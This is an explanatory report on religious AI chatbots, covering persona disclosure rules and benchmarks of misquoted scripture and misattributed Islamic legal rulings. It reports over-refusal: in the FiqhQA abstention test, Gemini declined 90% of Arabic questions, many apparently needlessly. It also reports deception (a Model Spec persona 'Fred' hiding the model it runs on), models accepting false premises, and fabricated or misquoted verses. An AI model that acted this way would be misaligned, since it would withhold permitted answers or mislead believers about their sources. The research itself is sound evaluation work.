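Rabbi Goldman, another generated character, had over 1.5 million Instagram followers before the platform removed the account. In his videos, he promised to reveal what Jews know about money and advertised a $9 guide on the subject. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism". Viewers would have learned from an ordinary disclosure that the rabbi did not exist, but they might still have believed that the stereotype had some basis in Jewish teaching.

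Two systems in the same report are more open. Shaykh AI, based on the teachings of the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi, tells users that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority, and that its answers come only from his approved teachings and official resources. Researchers at the University of Texas went further. They trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of recorded classes and lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, and it could direct him to the video and the moment where he had said what it attributed to him. "Very difficult to dispute that," he said. Dennett had to judge his model's answers by what he knew of his own views. With a timestamp, a stranger can check an attribution to Sarvapriyananda in a minute or two, though they still have to judge whether the answer represents the recording fairly.

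### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. In the October 2025 edition, honesty is a default that a developer can override only with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer names the model Fred and tells it to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that developers who use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

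Under these rules, an instruction to insist on being a real priest would probably count as explicit. A prompt that only describes a priest's life and manner is a harder case, since a developer can't switch off the honesty default by implication. OpenAI doesn't count invention as lying when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as with fake statistics for a satirical article, but people who ask a Catholic organisation's app about baptism do expect the truth.

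The nearest thing to claim-level marking in that edition is a guideline on uncertainty, which says a model can put a qualifier next to a significant part of its answer if it is unsure of that part. The qualifier shows how confident the model is, not where the claim came from. A model may be quite sure of a ruling it has inferred but unsure of the exact words of a genuine verse. OpenAI also wants citations "when appropriate" on topics with several perspectives. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should treat false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no new rule on marking the origin of claims.

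Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Claude’s new constitution*. In its announcement, Anthropic asks for high standards of honesty and says that ethical conduct, including honesty, should generally prevail when it conflicts with helpfulness to users and to the businesses that build on Claude. Under that ranking, a business would have less freedom to make a Claude-based priest insist on being real than OpenAI's Fred example gives to developers. The announcement contains no specific rule for religious personas and no request that Claude label the origin of each claim. An older Anthropic usage policy required businesses to tell people who chat directly with its models that they are dealing with an AI.

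Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that inform people when they are interacting directly with an AI (European Commission, 2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Another firm, William Fry (2026), says fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

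The duty has an exception for cases where AI use is already obvious, as the law firm Sidley points out. Catholic Answers might have relied on it, since both Costello and Check thought that no one could mistake the cartoon for a real priest. An app that claims to be a real priest living in Assisi would make that argument difficult. Yang Mun is a different case because he appears in videos and doesn't converse with anyone. The Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes, but it is less clear whether that requirement covers a monk who imitates no actual person.

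None of these EU duties concerns where individual claims come from. According to CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August*, providers must also make AI-generated text, images, audio and video identifiable as such. On a religious chatbot, such a mark would cover the whole answer, including any verse of Matthew the model had quoted correctly.

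## Invented and misquoted verses: tests on the Qur'an, hadith and the Bible

Misquotation is the easiest of the four errors to catch with software. If an answer presents words as a verse of the Qur'an, a program can search the Qur'an for them without anyone having to interpret them. Commentary is harder to check this way because a fair summary of an interpreter's book may not share a single sentence with it, and extrapolation has no source wording to search for. But a 2025 competition in Arabic language technology showed that even checking quotations takes more than a text search.

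IslamicEval 2025 was a shared task, a competition in which organisers publish data and a scoring method and teams try to build the best system. It covered the Qur'an and hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and the results.

### What six models quoted

The organisers put 251 Arabic questions on Islamic law, Qur'an interpretation and other religious topics to six models and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies then highlighted every passage that an answer presented as a verse or a hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect. For each incorrect passage, they supplied the genuine text if they could identify it and wrote "Wrong" if they could not.

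The annotators marked a quotation incorrect if it contained any mistake or left out part of a verse. Arabic writes short vowels as optional marks called diacritics, and a wrong mark counted as a mistake but a missing one didn't. The annotators did not check verse numbers, hadith references, or whether a quotation was relevant to the question.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
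|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned, with RAG | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the roughly 6,800 total quotations were incorrect. Only three of the 564 hadiths Llama produced were right. ALLaM, a model of about the same size built for Arabic and English, did far better. All six models are small by 2026 standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the leading systems misquote today.

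The two Gemma models came from the Fanar team in Qatar, whose assistant Fanar-Sadiq has its own quotation check. Giving the model retrieved documents raised the share of correct verses from 65% to 82%, but it still wrote out each verse itself and got almost one in five wrong. Mubarak and colleagues don't break the errors down by kind, so a genuine verse with its ending missing counts the same as an invented one.

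### Finding, judging and correcting a quotation

The organisers split the checking into three subtasks. In the first, a system had to find the quotations in an answer, including the false ones. In the second, it received the quotations and judged whether each was correct. In the third, it received incorrect quotations and had to return the genuine text or say that there was none. Teams could use the full Qur'an and the hadith collections the organisers supplied.

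| Subtask | Best team | Score | Score of a trivial strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Burhan AI | 90.1% (macro F1) | 36.2%, marking nothing |
| Judging | TCE | 89.8% (accuracy) | 70.0%, calling every quotation correct |
| Correcting | HUMAIN | 68.2% (accuracy) | 67.5%, calling every error uncorrectable |

For the first subtask, the scoring program labels every character of an answer as verse, hadith or neither. F1 combines the share of characters the system marked correctly, out of all those it marked, with the share it found of those it should have marked. Macro F1 gives the three classes equal weight because most characters belong to neither kind of quotation, and a system could otherwise score well by marking nothing.

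Finding quotations is difficult, even though writers usually introduce them with a phrase such as "God Almighty said". The team Isnad AI built its training examples around such stock phrases and scored only 67.0%. Mubarak and colleagues concluded that lists of rules and patterns can't cover the many ways models introduce and distort quotations.

On correction, the trivial strategy scores 67.5% because the annotators could find no genuine text behind about two-thirds of the errors. For those quotations, the right response was to say that they could not be corrected. HUMAIN's system beat the trivial strategy by only about two quotations in roughly 300. It restored some genuine texts, which the trivial strategy never does, but lost nearly as many points elsewhere, for example by "correcting" passages that had no original. A wrong correction can do more harm than a refusal, because it attaches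 a real verse to a claim that the verse may not support.

### HUMAIN's entry, step by step

The entry from HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, involves a lot of work before and after the text search. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o copies out the whole answer and puts square brackets around each quotation, with a tag for Qur'an or hadith. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the team did no extra training. Since the model may drop a word or change the spacing as it copies, another program uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm to align the copy with the original and transfer the brackets to the right characters. This stage scored 87.2% on the test with GPT-4o and 78.1% with ALLaM-34B.

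The second stage judges each quotation. The program removes diacritics and punctuation from both the quotation and the reference texts, and reduces variant forms of a letter to one form. If a passage seems to contain several verses, the program splits it at signs such as asterisks or verse numbers and checks each part. It then looks for an exact match. If a supposed verse has none, the program finds the *longest common subsequence* (the longest series of elements that two texts share in the same order) between it and the closest verses, and accepts the quotation if the similarity is at least 0.90. The program is stricter with hadith, whose cleaned words must appear unbroken somewhere in the collections.

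A threshold of 0.90 can fail a short quotation but pass a longer one with the same mistake. For an English example counted in words, suppose an answer quotes Psalm 119:105 in the King James Version as "Thy law is a lamp unto my feet", with "law" in place of "word". Seven of the eight words match, so the quotation scores 0.875 and fails. If the answer continues correctly with "and a light unto my path", 13 of the 14 words match, so it scores 0.93 and passes. Under IslamicEval's rules, both quotations would be incorrect.

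HUMAIN accepted this weakness because exact matching rejected too many genuine verses. On the development data, which teams use to tune their systems before the final test, exact matching judged 88% of verses correctly and the 0.90 threshold judged 91% correctly. Exact matching did better with hadiths. 97% of those it accepted were genuine, but it rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones. On the final test, the second stage judged 90.2% of verses and 76.7% of hadiths correctly, or 86.1% overall.

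The third stage looks for the correct text of a misquoted verse or hadith. The program collects candidates that share words or three-letter sequences with the quotation. It tries an exact match first and then the common-subsequence measure. A separate language model then scores the 20 best candidates for similarity of meaning, and the program combines this score with the earlier one. If no candidate reaches 0.85 for a verse or 0.75 for a hadith, the program labels the quotation uncorrectable. The common-subsequence measure alone scored 57.5% on the test, and adding exact matching raised this to 65.9%. Both scores are below that of the trivial strategy. Adding the comparison of meaning raised the system's score to just above it.

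Omayrah and colleagues describe a case where even the official answer is doubtful. A model invented a partly nonsensical verse, and the annotators corrected it to a genuine verse that shared little more than a couple of words with it and had no real connection in meaning. Omayrah and colleagues suggest that offering no correction might have been better.

### A language model as the judge

*TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025) describes the program built by TCE, the team that did best at judging quotations. The program first retrieves the passages in the reference texts that are most similar to a quotation. GPT-4o then compares the quotation with each passage in turn and stops at the first match. Its instructions require a word-for-word match for the Qur'an but allow small differences for hadith, since authentic reports of the same saying vary in wording.

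On the development data, GPT-4o accepted nearly 99% of the genuine quotations, but about 13% of everything it accepted was false. For a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, that figure was about 35%. ElKoumy and colleagues think the false verses looked too much like real ones. For a religious assistant, accepting a false quotation is worse than rejecting a genuine one, because a reader who sees that a verse has passed a check has less reason to look it up.

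When the team removed diacritics, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, with a larger loss for verses than for hadiths. HUMAIN's program removes them before comparing texts, so it would pass a quotation whose only fault was a wrong vowel mark, even though the competition's rules count that as an error.

### What a text match can't settle

The Qur'an is one of the easiest texts to check quotations against, because it is fairly short and its wording is standardised. Even so, genuine quotations can differ from the stored text. Printed copies normally use the traditional Uthmani spelling, while ordinary Arabic writing uses modern spelling, with or without diacritics. A program has to ignore these differences but still catch a changed word.

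Whether a partial quotation counts as an error is a matter of judgement. IslamicEval counted incomplete verses as errors, but believers often quote parts of verses. A program that accepts any unbroken string of words from the text, however, would accept misleading fragments. Qur'an 4:43 tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk, so an answer that quoted only "do not approach prayer" would match the text exactly but turn the verse into a ban on prayer.

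Hadith adds two difficulties. A hadith consists of a report (*matn*) and the chain of people who passed it on (*isnad*). The same saying can appear in the collections with different chains and wordings, so there may be no single text to compare a quotation with. Scholars also grade hadiths by reliability, from sound to weak to fabricated. IslamicEval's annotators checked hadiths against six authoritative collections. Two of these, by al-Bukhari and Muslim, aim to contain only sound hadiths, but the other four include some that scholars grade as weak. A match in one of those four confirms the wording but doesn't show whether scholars accept that the Prophet said it.

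The competition was also entirely in Arabic. Mubarak and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people share hadiths in languages such as Turkish, Malay and Urdu, where a checker would also need to know which translation an answer is quoting.

Another limit is that IslamicEval 2025 ignored references, so it counted a genuine verse with the wrong chapter number as correct. In *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, IslamicEval announces a second edition for 2026 that separates each citation into verse, hadith text, chain of narrators and claimed source, and adds a subtask on relevance.

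General assistants often leave out the reference. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined answers on Islam from chatbots including ChatGPT and Copilot, and found this problem more often than wholly invented content. Answers gave a hadith without the book or number, or wrote "The Prophet said" or "Scholars have said" without citing a source. A hadith without a reference may be genuine, but the reader has to search the collections to find out.

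### Preventing errors, or declining to judge

Because correction worked poorly, Mubarak and colleagues recommend preventing false quotations while the model writes, for instance by using RAG to restrict it to authentic sources. RAG depends on retrieving the right passages, which was also difficult. In another part of the competition, systems had to find up to 20 passages from the Qur'an or al-Bukhari's collection that answered a question. The best system had a mean average precision of 0.335, where 1 would mean ranking every suitable passage above all others.

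That score may be low partly because the right answer is hard to define. Three specialists labelled each passage, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for hadith, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. There is usually a definite answer to whether certain words are in the Qur'an, but even people who know the text well can disagree about whether a verse answers someone's question, because that is partly a matter of interpretation.

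A checker can also decline to decide. Every system in IslamicEval 2025 had to call each quotation correct or incorrect. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, add abstention to the judging subtask. Their system collects verdicts on each quotation from seven model runs and gives no verdict if the runs' disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on part of the data, using a deliberately cautious estimate of the error rate. The method can't catch a mistake that all seven runs make, which is a real risk when a false verse closely resembles a genuine one.

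### HalluTruthQA and HalluScoring 2026

Two projects from 2026 test complete answers, including any quotations in them. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,000 Arabic questions, divided equally among Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. One Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B, answered all of them. Experts marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one false or unsupported claim, so a correct answer that misquoted a verse as evidence would count as hallucinated.

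IslamicEval labels a whole quotation as right or wrong, while HalluTruthQA marks the exact characters that are wrong and adds a written explanation. If an answer invents a quotation and separately gives a wrong verse number, its annotators mark two errors. They marked 686 errors in the 1,000 answers on Islam. Of those answers, 497 (49.7%) contained at least one error, compared with 353 of the 1,000 on history. The published totals cover errors of every kind, so 49.7% is not a rate of misquotation.

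HalluScoring 2026, a shared task with 13 teams, also used these data. Entries could use models of at most 13 billion parameters and could not retrieve anything during the test (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*). Unlike in IslamicEval, where systems could look up a verse, the results therefore show how well a small model can recognise errors from memory.

In the subtask on Islam, a system read a question and Fanar's answer, decided whether the answer contained an error, and then picked the right answer from six similar options. Half of the score came from the first decision and half from the share of questions on which both decisions were right. The best team, Anhnamxtanh, scored 88.2% when its system saw the six options from the start and 85.9% when it judged Fanar's answer before seeing them. Fanar, judging its own answers, scored 66.2% and 62.8% in the same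 two conditions.

Anhnamxtanh's model selects one option as true and separately selects the option that best matches Fanar's answer. If the two selections are the same, the system passes the answer. Otherwise, it reports an error. The method requires ready-made options, which a chatbot's users don't have.

Another subtask asked systems only to spot errors in answers on many subjects. Systems were scored by AUC-ROC, the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The best team, REGLAT, scored 94.1% on the mixture of questions used in development. It scored 77.2% on the final test, which consisted entirely of questions that tend to make models hallucinate, the ones where people would most need a detector. One of the organisers' basic systems scored 76.4%.

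*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) examines the mistakes of one system built for the task on Islam. In one case, the detector accepted an answer in which Fanar attributed a prayer to the prophet Hud. The prayer is in Qur'an 7:89, but the prophet Shu'ayb says it there, so a search for the words would not have caught the error.

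Another question was which verse makes fasting obligatory. The official answer was Qur'an 2:183, and Fanar gave 2:185, which also commands fasting in Ramadan. Ziani considers Fanar's answer defensible, so the detector lost a point for accepting an answer that a scholar might also accept. Such cases become more common as tests move from a verse's wording to its use, and more common still when the claim is about a school of law.

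In Ziani's third example, Fanar named Anas ibn Malik as the last of the Prophet's companions to die. The system correctly reported an error but then chose Anas ibn Malik again from the six options, although the official answer was Abu al-Tufayl. A system can therefore detect a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one. IslamicEval's entrants were likewise better at judging quotations than at correcting them.

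### The YouVersion figures for the Bible

The most widely repeated figures on how often AI models misquote the Bible come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. He told Christian Daily International that the best model misquotes scripture "at least 15% of the time" when working with the most popular translations, and that some models misquote it up to 60% of the time. Christianity Daily's *AI Models Misquote Scripture 15% to 60% of the Time* and Premier Christian News' *YouVersion CEO warns AI misquotes scripture up to 60% of the time* also covered the interview. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) reported the figures on 29 March 2026.

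These reports repeat one person's statement, so they don't confirm one another. Christianity Daily's article doesn't name the models, describe the method, give the number of verses, list the translations or define a misquotation. Gruenewald said that "every word and punctuation is meaningful" in Bible translation, which suggests that even a missing comma might count. If so, some of the 15% could be differences that most readers wouldn't notice. IslamicEval, by comparison, ignored punctuation around a quotation but counted a shortened verse as an error.

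How the model is asked would matter too. Quoting John 3:16 in the New International Version on request is easier than choosing and quoting a less famous verse while giving advice. If a model asked for the New International Version gives the wording of another translation, a strict comparison counts that as a misquotation, though every word comes from a real Bible. Without knowing which kind of request YouVersion tested, one can't say how often an ordinary user would see an altered verse.

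The figures are not implausible. ALLaM got 16% of its Qur'an verses wrong, and other models in IslamicEval did much worse. But those were small models quoting Arabic under different rules, so their results can't be used to check what Gruenewald said about English Bibles and the best models of early 2026.

Gruenewald raised the subject again in November 2026. Christianity Today's *YouVersion's Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) presents his view that, without safeguards, chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation. *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a summary of the interview on the German Christian site Jesus.de, adds his worry that unreliable quotations could over time change how people understand God's word. He is concerned that many small changes add up, so a slightly altered verse matters to him even when the rest of the answer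 is sound.

YouVersion has kept a chatbot for theological questions out of its app because of these errors, though its staff use AI for programming. According to Christianity Daily, Gruenewald said that the organisation had privately urged AI developers to handle scripture better and would help them get accurate Bible texts if they did. A developer with such a text could have software copy each verse into the answer, so the model would only have to choose the verse.

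## Crediting a ruling to the right school of Islamic law

Muslims often ask assistants what religious law permits, and the answer usually comes from jurists who interpreted the texts. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Sunnis generally accept all four as valid. All four work from the Qur'an and hadith, but they use different methods to derive rules and sometimes reach different rulings from the same passage. An assistant can therefore quote scripture word for word and still credit a ruling to a school that rejects it.

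The schools disagree about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. According to hadith, the Prophet held this prayer for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues summarise the positions in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025). Abu Hanifa and Malik held that the prayer was a privilege of the Prophet, so it is not prescribed for other Muslims. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it is prescribed, and that anyone who calls it a privilege must produce evidence. An assistant that quoted the hadith accurately but added that Malikis therefore hold this prayer would misattribute the ruling.

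### Asking for a particular school's ruling

Atif and colleagues built a test called FiqhQA, after *fiqh*, the Arabic word for Islamic jurisprudence. They took rulings on topics such as prayer, fasting, marriage and pilgrimage from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions side by side. GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, and native Arabic speakers checked them. The test has 120 questions, each with a reference answer for each of the four schools, in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

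Six models received each question with the name of a school. GPT-4o then compared their answers with the reference and rated them wrong, partly correct or fully correct. The table shows the share of answers rated fully correct.

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | English average | Arabic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% | 41% | 26% |
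| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 24% | 6% |
| ALLaM | 27% | 26% | 21% | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 21% | 14% | 11% | 15% | 7% |

*The columns for the four schools are for English questions.*

Every model did worse in Arabic, although the encyclopedia is in Arabic and the English questions are translations. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o does best on Hanafi law because websites such as IslamQA.org have more Hanafi material. They write that Gemini has no such gap, but their own figures show one nearly as large. More accurate Hanafi reference answers may also explain the gap, since the researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes.

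"Fully correct" was a demanding standard, since an answer could be marked only partly correct just for adding relevant information. Another 38% of GPT-4o's English answers were partly correct. The grading also ignored differences in vocabulary. *Wajib* (obligatory) has a specific meaning in Hanafi law, but other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*, so a reader who isn't told which school is using the word can't be sure what it requires.

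GPT-4o wrote the question-and-answer pairs, was one of the models tested, and judged the answers. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ones in English (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well in Arabic (0.68). The human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.82 and 0.69. All six models are old by late 2026, so the differences between schools and languages are of more lasting interest than the scores.

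### When a model should say "I don't know"

Atif and colleagues also tested abstention on a tenth of the questions. They told the three best models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for mistakes. In a stricter version of the prompt, they added that the user would be imprisoned and fined too.

The encyclopedia contains an answer to every question in FiqhQA, so the test has no questions that a model should always refuse. A model should abstain where it would otherwise be wrong, so its refusals have to be read alongside its remaining errors. With the milder prompt, GPT-4o refused none of the English questions and got about 45% wrong, all of which it should have refused. Gemini refused about 20% and still got 40% wrong.

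In Arabic, by contrast, Gemini refused 90% of the questions, answered about 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. Many of its refusals were probably unnecessary, because it had been at least partly correct 77% of the time on the full Arabic set without the warning. In English, Fanar refused 25% of questions under the milder prompt but only 4% under the stricter one, when it got 54% wrong. Small differences mean little with just 12 questions per school in each language, but threats in a prompt are not a dependable way to control how often a model declines to answer.

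A refusal can also result from a poor search. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) compared a system that searched the Qur'an once with one that could search repeatedly and read particular verses before answering. They graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In their error analysis, the second system correctly answered 36 questions that the first had failed. The first had refused 24 of these and answered 12 wrongly, so in most cases the evidence existed but the first search hadn't led to an answer.

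Bhatia and colleagues chose questions with a single answer and left disputed ones for future work. When a question is disputed, an assistant can report the competing positions instead of abstaining or choosing a side. For example, if it knows the four positions on the funeral prayer, it can give all four and say who holds each.

### IslamicLegalBench: whose opinion is in the book?

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of law. An Islamic law expert read 38 legal works from the eighth century to modern times and extracted 271 questions with answers. The works come from seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the much smaller Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shi'i Islam. The team used the extracted questions to make 718 test questions at three levels of difficulty.

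| Level | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 509 | Name a book's school, author or century; say whether it covers a topic; say which other jurists it cites; recall a legal maxim |
| Moderate | 112 | List the conditions for a valid contract; distinguish similar rules; combine provisions of a legal code |
| High | 97 | Explain the reason for a ruling; apply a rule to a new case; compare positions; connect a case to a maxim |

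The nine models had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the reference and scored it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. The scoring rules count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with any partly correct answer that contains something invented. Giving the wrong century therefore counts as a hallucination, just as inventing a ruling does. The published figures don't always follow this rule. When GPT-5 connected cases to maxims, 24% of its answers were incorrect but only 6% were counted as hallucinations, so the hallucination rates are approximate.

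Two experts independently graded 140 of the answers without seeing o3's scores. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73, and o3's average agreement with them was 0.81. By this measure, o3 was as good a judge as another expert. But the sample covered only the moderate and high levels, so nobody checked o3's grading of the questions about which jurists a book cites.

The results below are for prompts that included a few worked examples.

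| Model | Correct overall | Hallucinated | Book's school correct | Cited jurists correct | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 21% | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 19% | 90% | 35% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 28% | 90% | 37% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 62% | 28% | 82% | 35% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 34% | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 38% | 63% | 31% | 47% |
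| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 32% | 76% | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 59% | 33% | 23% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 57% | 27% | 19% | 73% |

The best models nearly always identified which school a book belonged to, but none reliably identified whose opinions it reported. One question is whether a work on sales by al-Shaybani, an early Hanafi, mentions other jurists' views on contracts to manufacture goods. It does. Abu Hanifa allowed these contracts under specific conditions, while his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani allowed them more broadly. All three are Hanafis, so the label "Hanafi" would not show who held which view. Rashi's comment on Leviticus raised a similar difficulty, because a complete label had to name both Rashi and Akiva.

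GPT-5 refused 1% of these questions and hallucinated on 41%, while Claude refused 27%, hallucinated on 24%, and gave fewer correct answers. About two-thirds of GPT-5's hallucinations were in partly correct answers. These are hard for a reader to catch, because an answer may name one jurist correctly and attribute to the other a view he never held.

Fifty-one questions contained a deliberate false premise. One asked how *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a Hanafi work, exemplifies Maliki methods. A good answer corrects the school instead of describing the book's supposed Maliki features. Elmahjub and colleagues say in their abstract that six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such premises, but their detailed results show five. Worked examples raised average acceptance from 37% to 41%. A user can therefore introduce a misattribution, and a weak model may then supply reasons for it.

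Surprisingly, GPT-5 did worse at the moderate level (54%) than at the high one (65%). Elmahjub and colleagues explain that a model can discuss the purpose of a rule in general terms, but a list of conditions has to match a particular text. In their example, Claude listed the conditions that Abu Hanifa set for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. It added that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery, and both additions counted as invented. But the reference answer may be incomplete. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, credits Abu Hanifa with a seventh condition, that the contract must name the place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport.

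Small differences in overall score mean little. The score is a plain average of 13 tasks, so the task of comparing schools, with five questions, counts as much as the one with 267. One answer on the five-question task moves the overall score by 1.5 points, and GPT-5 leads Claude by two. That task doesn't always compare schools, either, since one of the published examples contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf.

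### The school a model chooses when nobody names one

People often ask what "Islam" says without naming a school. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests which school's ruling models choose in that case. The benchmark has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Of these, 4,000 are about law and come from a modern encyclopedia of the four schools. In 800 of the law questions, no school is named and each of the four options is one school's ruling. Every option is valid, and a model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

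One question is whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. In the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and a guardian may only object. In the other three, it is invalid or void, with slightly different wording. A model that has learned that such marriages are invalid must still pick one of these three, so its choice may depend more on the wording than on the school. If many of the 800 questions are like this, an even split between schools means that rulings shared by several schools appear more often than the others.

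Of the 26 models, Gemini 3 Flash came very close to choosing the schools equally often. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi preference may come from training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. But Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which produced several of these models, are traditionally Hanbali.

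The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from an even split, and report that only Claude Opus 4.5 still had a significant lean after they corrected for testing 26 models. Claude's chi-squared value was 16, but GPT-5.1's 35.6% share of 800 answers would give at least 48, which should have made its lean far more significant. Either one of the figures is wrong or far fewer than 800 of GPT-5.1's answers counted. Some models probably lean towards a school, but the size of the lean is uncertain.

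Such a lean matters because it produces unlabelled commentary. Suppose a widow asks whether she can marry without a guardian, and an assistant replies that Islam doesn't recognise such a marriage. Three schools teach this, so the model hasn't invented it, but the reply presents their interpretation as the position of Islam. If the widow is a Hanafi, her school would accept the marriage.

Even if a model favored no school, its rulings could still lack labels showing which school they came from. A model that chose each school a quarter of the time would pass a test for bias, but a user might get a Hanafi ruling on marriage and a Maliki one on prayer without knowing that they came from different schools. Malaysian scholars whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite recommend that an AI system either state which tradition it follows or present answers from several sources.

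A vague statement such as "scholars differ on this" isn't enough either, because it could reflect real disagreement among jurists or just thin or noisy training data. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can easily confuse these two kinds of uncertainty.

### What a single expected answer can measure

Most of these tests compare an answer with one reference answer, which makes grading practical but limits what we can conclude from the scores. FiqhQA names the school in the question, and IslamicLegalBench supplies the book, author and school for most of its harder tasks. A model can therefore get full marks without saying which school a ruling comes from. The prompts in FiqhQA's abstention test also told models to leave out evidence from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example.

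Multiple choice makes the task easier still, because the model only has to recognise the right ruling. GPT-4o answered 78.5% of IslamicMMLU's other 3,200 legal questions correctly, but only 28% of its free-form Arabic answers in FiqhQA were fully correct. The questions and sources differ, so not all of the gap is due to the format.

Grading against a single reference answer can also penalise a valid answer. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic finance and Islamic law, has a model grade each fatwa, or legal opinion, out of ten. Four points are for matching the ruling and main justification of one reference fatwa. An answer that correctly gave another school's ruling could lose all four.

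The test may favour one school. For *IslamicTurathBench*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,465 questions from 35 works of Islamic scholarship. They tied each question to a recorded source because legitimate disagreement makes grading unstable unless the expected answer has clear limits. But all six of their works on jurisprudence belong to the Shafi'i school, and they acknowledge that they don't cover every school. Anyone who sees only a model's score for "jurisprudence" could easily mistake knowledge of Shafi'i law for knowledge of Islamic law in general.

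*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* is the study closest to ordinary use. Participants in Australia and Britain put open questions to six AI systems, and the answers were less reliable on law and on topics where the schools differ than on the Qur'an and ethics. The evidence is limited because the conclusions rest on five of the ten sets of questions. One survey question was whether Islam allows music, but it included an instruction to explain the different opinions. A user who doesn't know that the schools disagree wouldn't think to add that instruction.

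## How citations are attached and scored, and what the scores miss

A reader who gets a ruling on music or marriage can judge it better if the answer cites the book behind it. But the citation may be to a book that doesn't exist, or to a real page that doesn't contain the ruling. People also tend to trust citations without opening them. Earlier research cited in *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that even random citations significantly increase trust in a chatbot's answer.

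Developers attach citations in four main ways, which differ in what software can guarantee about the result.

### Citing while writing

With RAG, software can number the retrieved passages in the prompt and tell the model to give a number after each statement. The model then generates the statement and citation together, as in "Rashi quotes Rabbi Akiva [2]", and software turns the number into a title or link.

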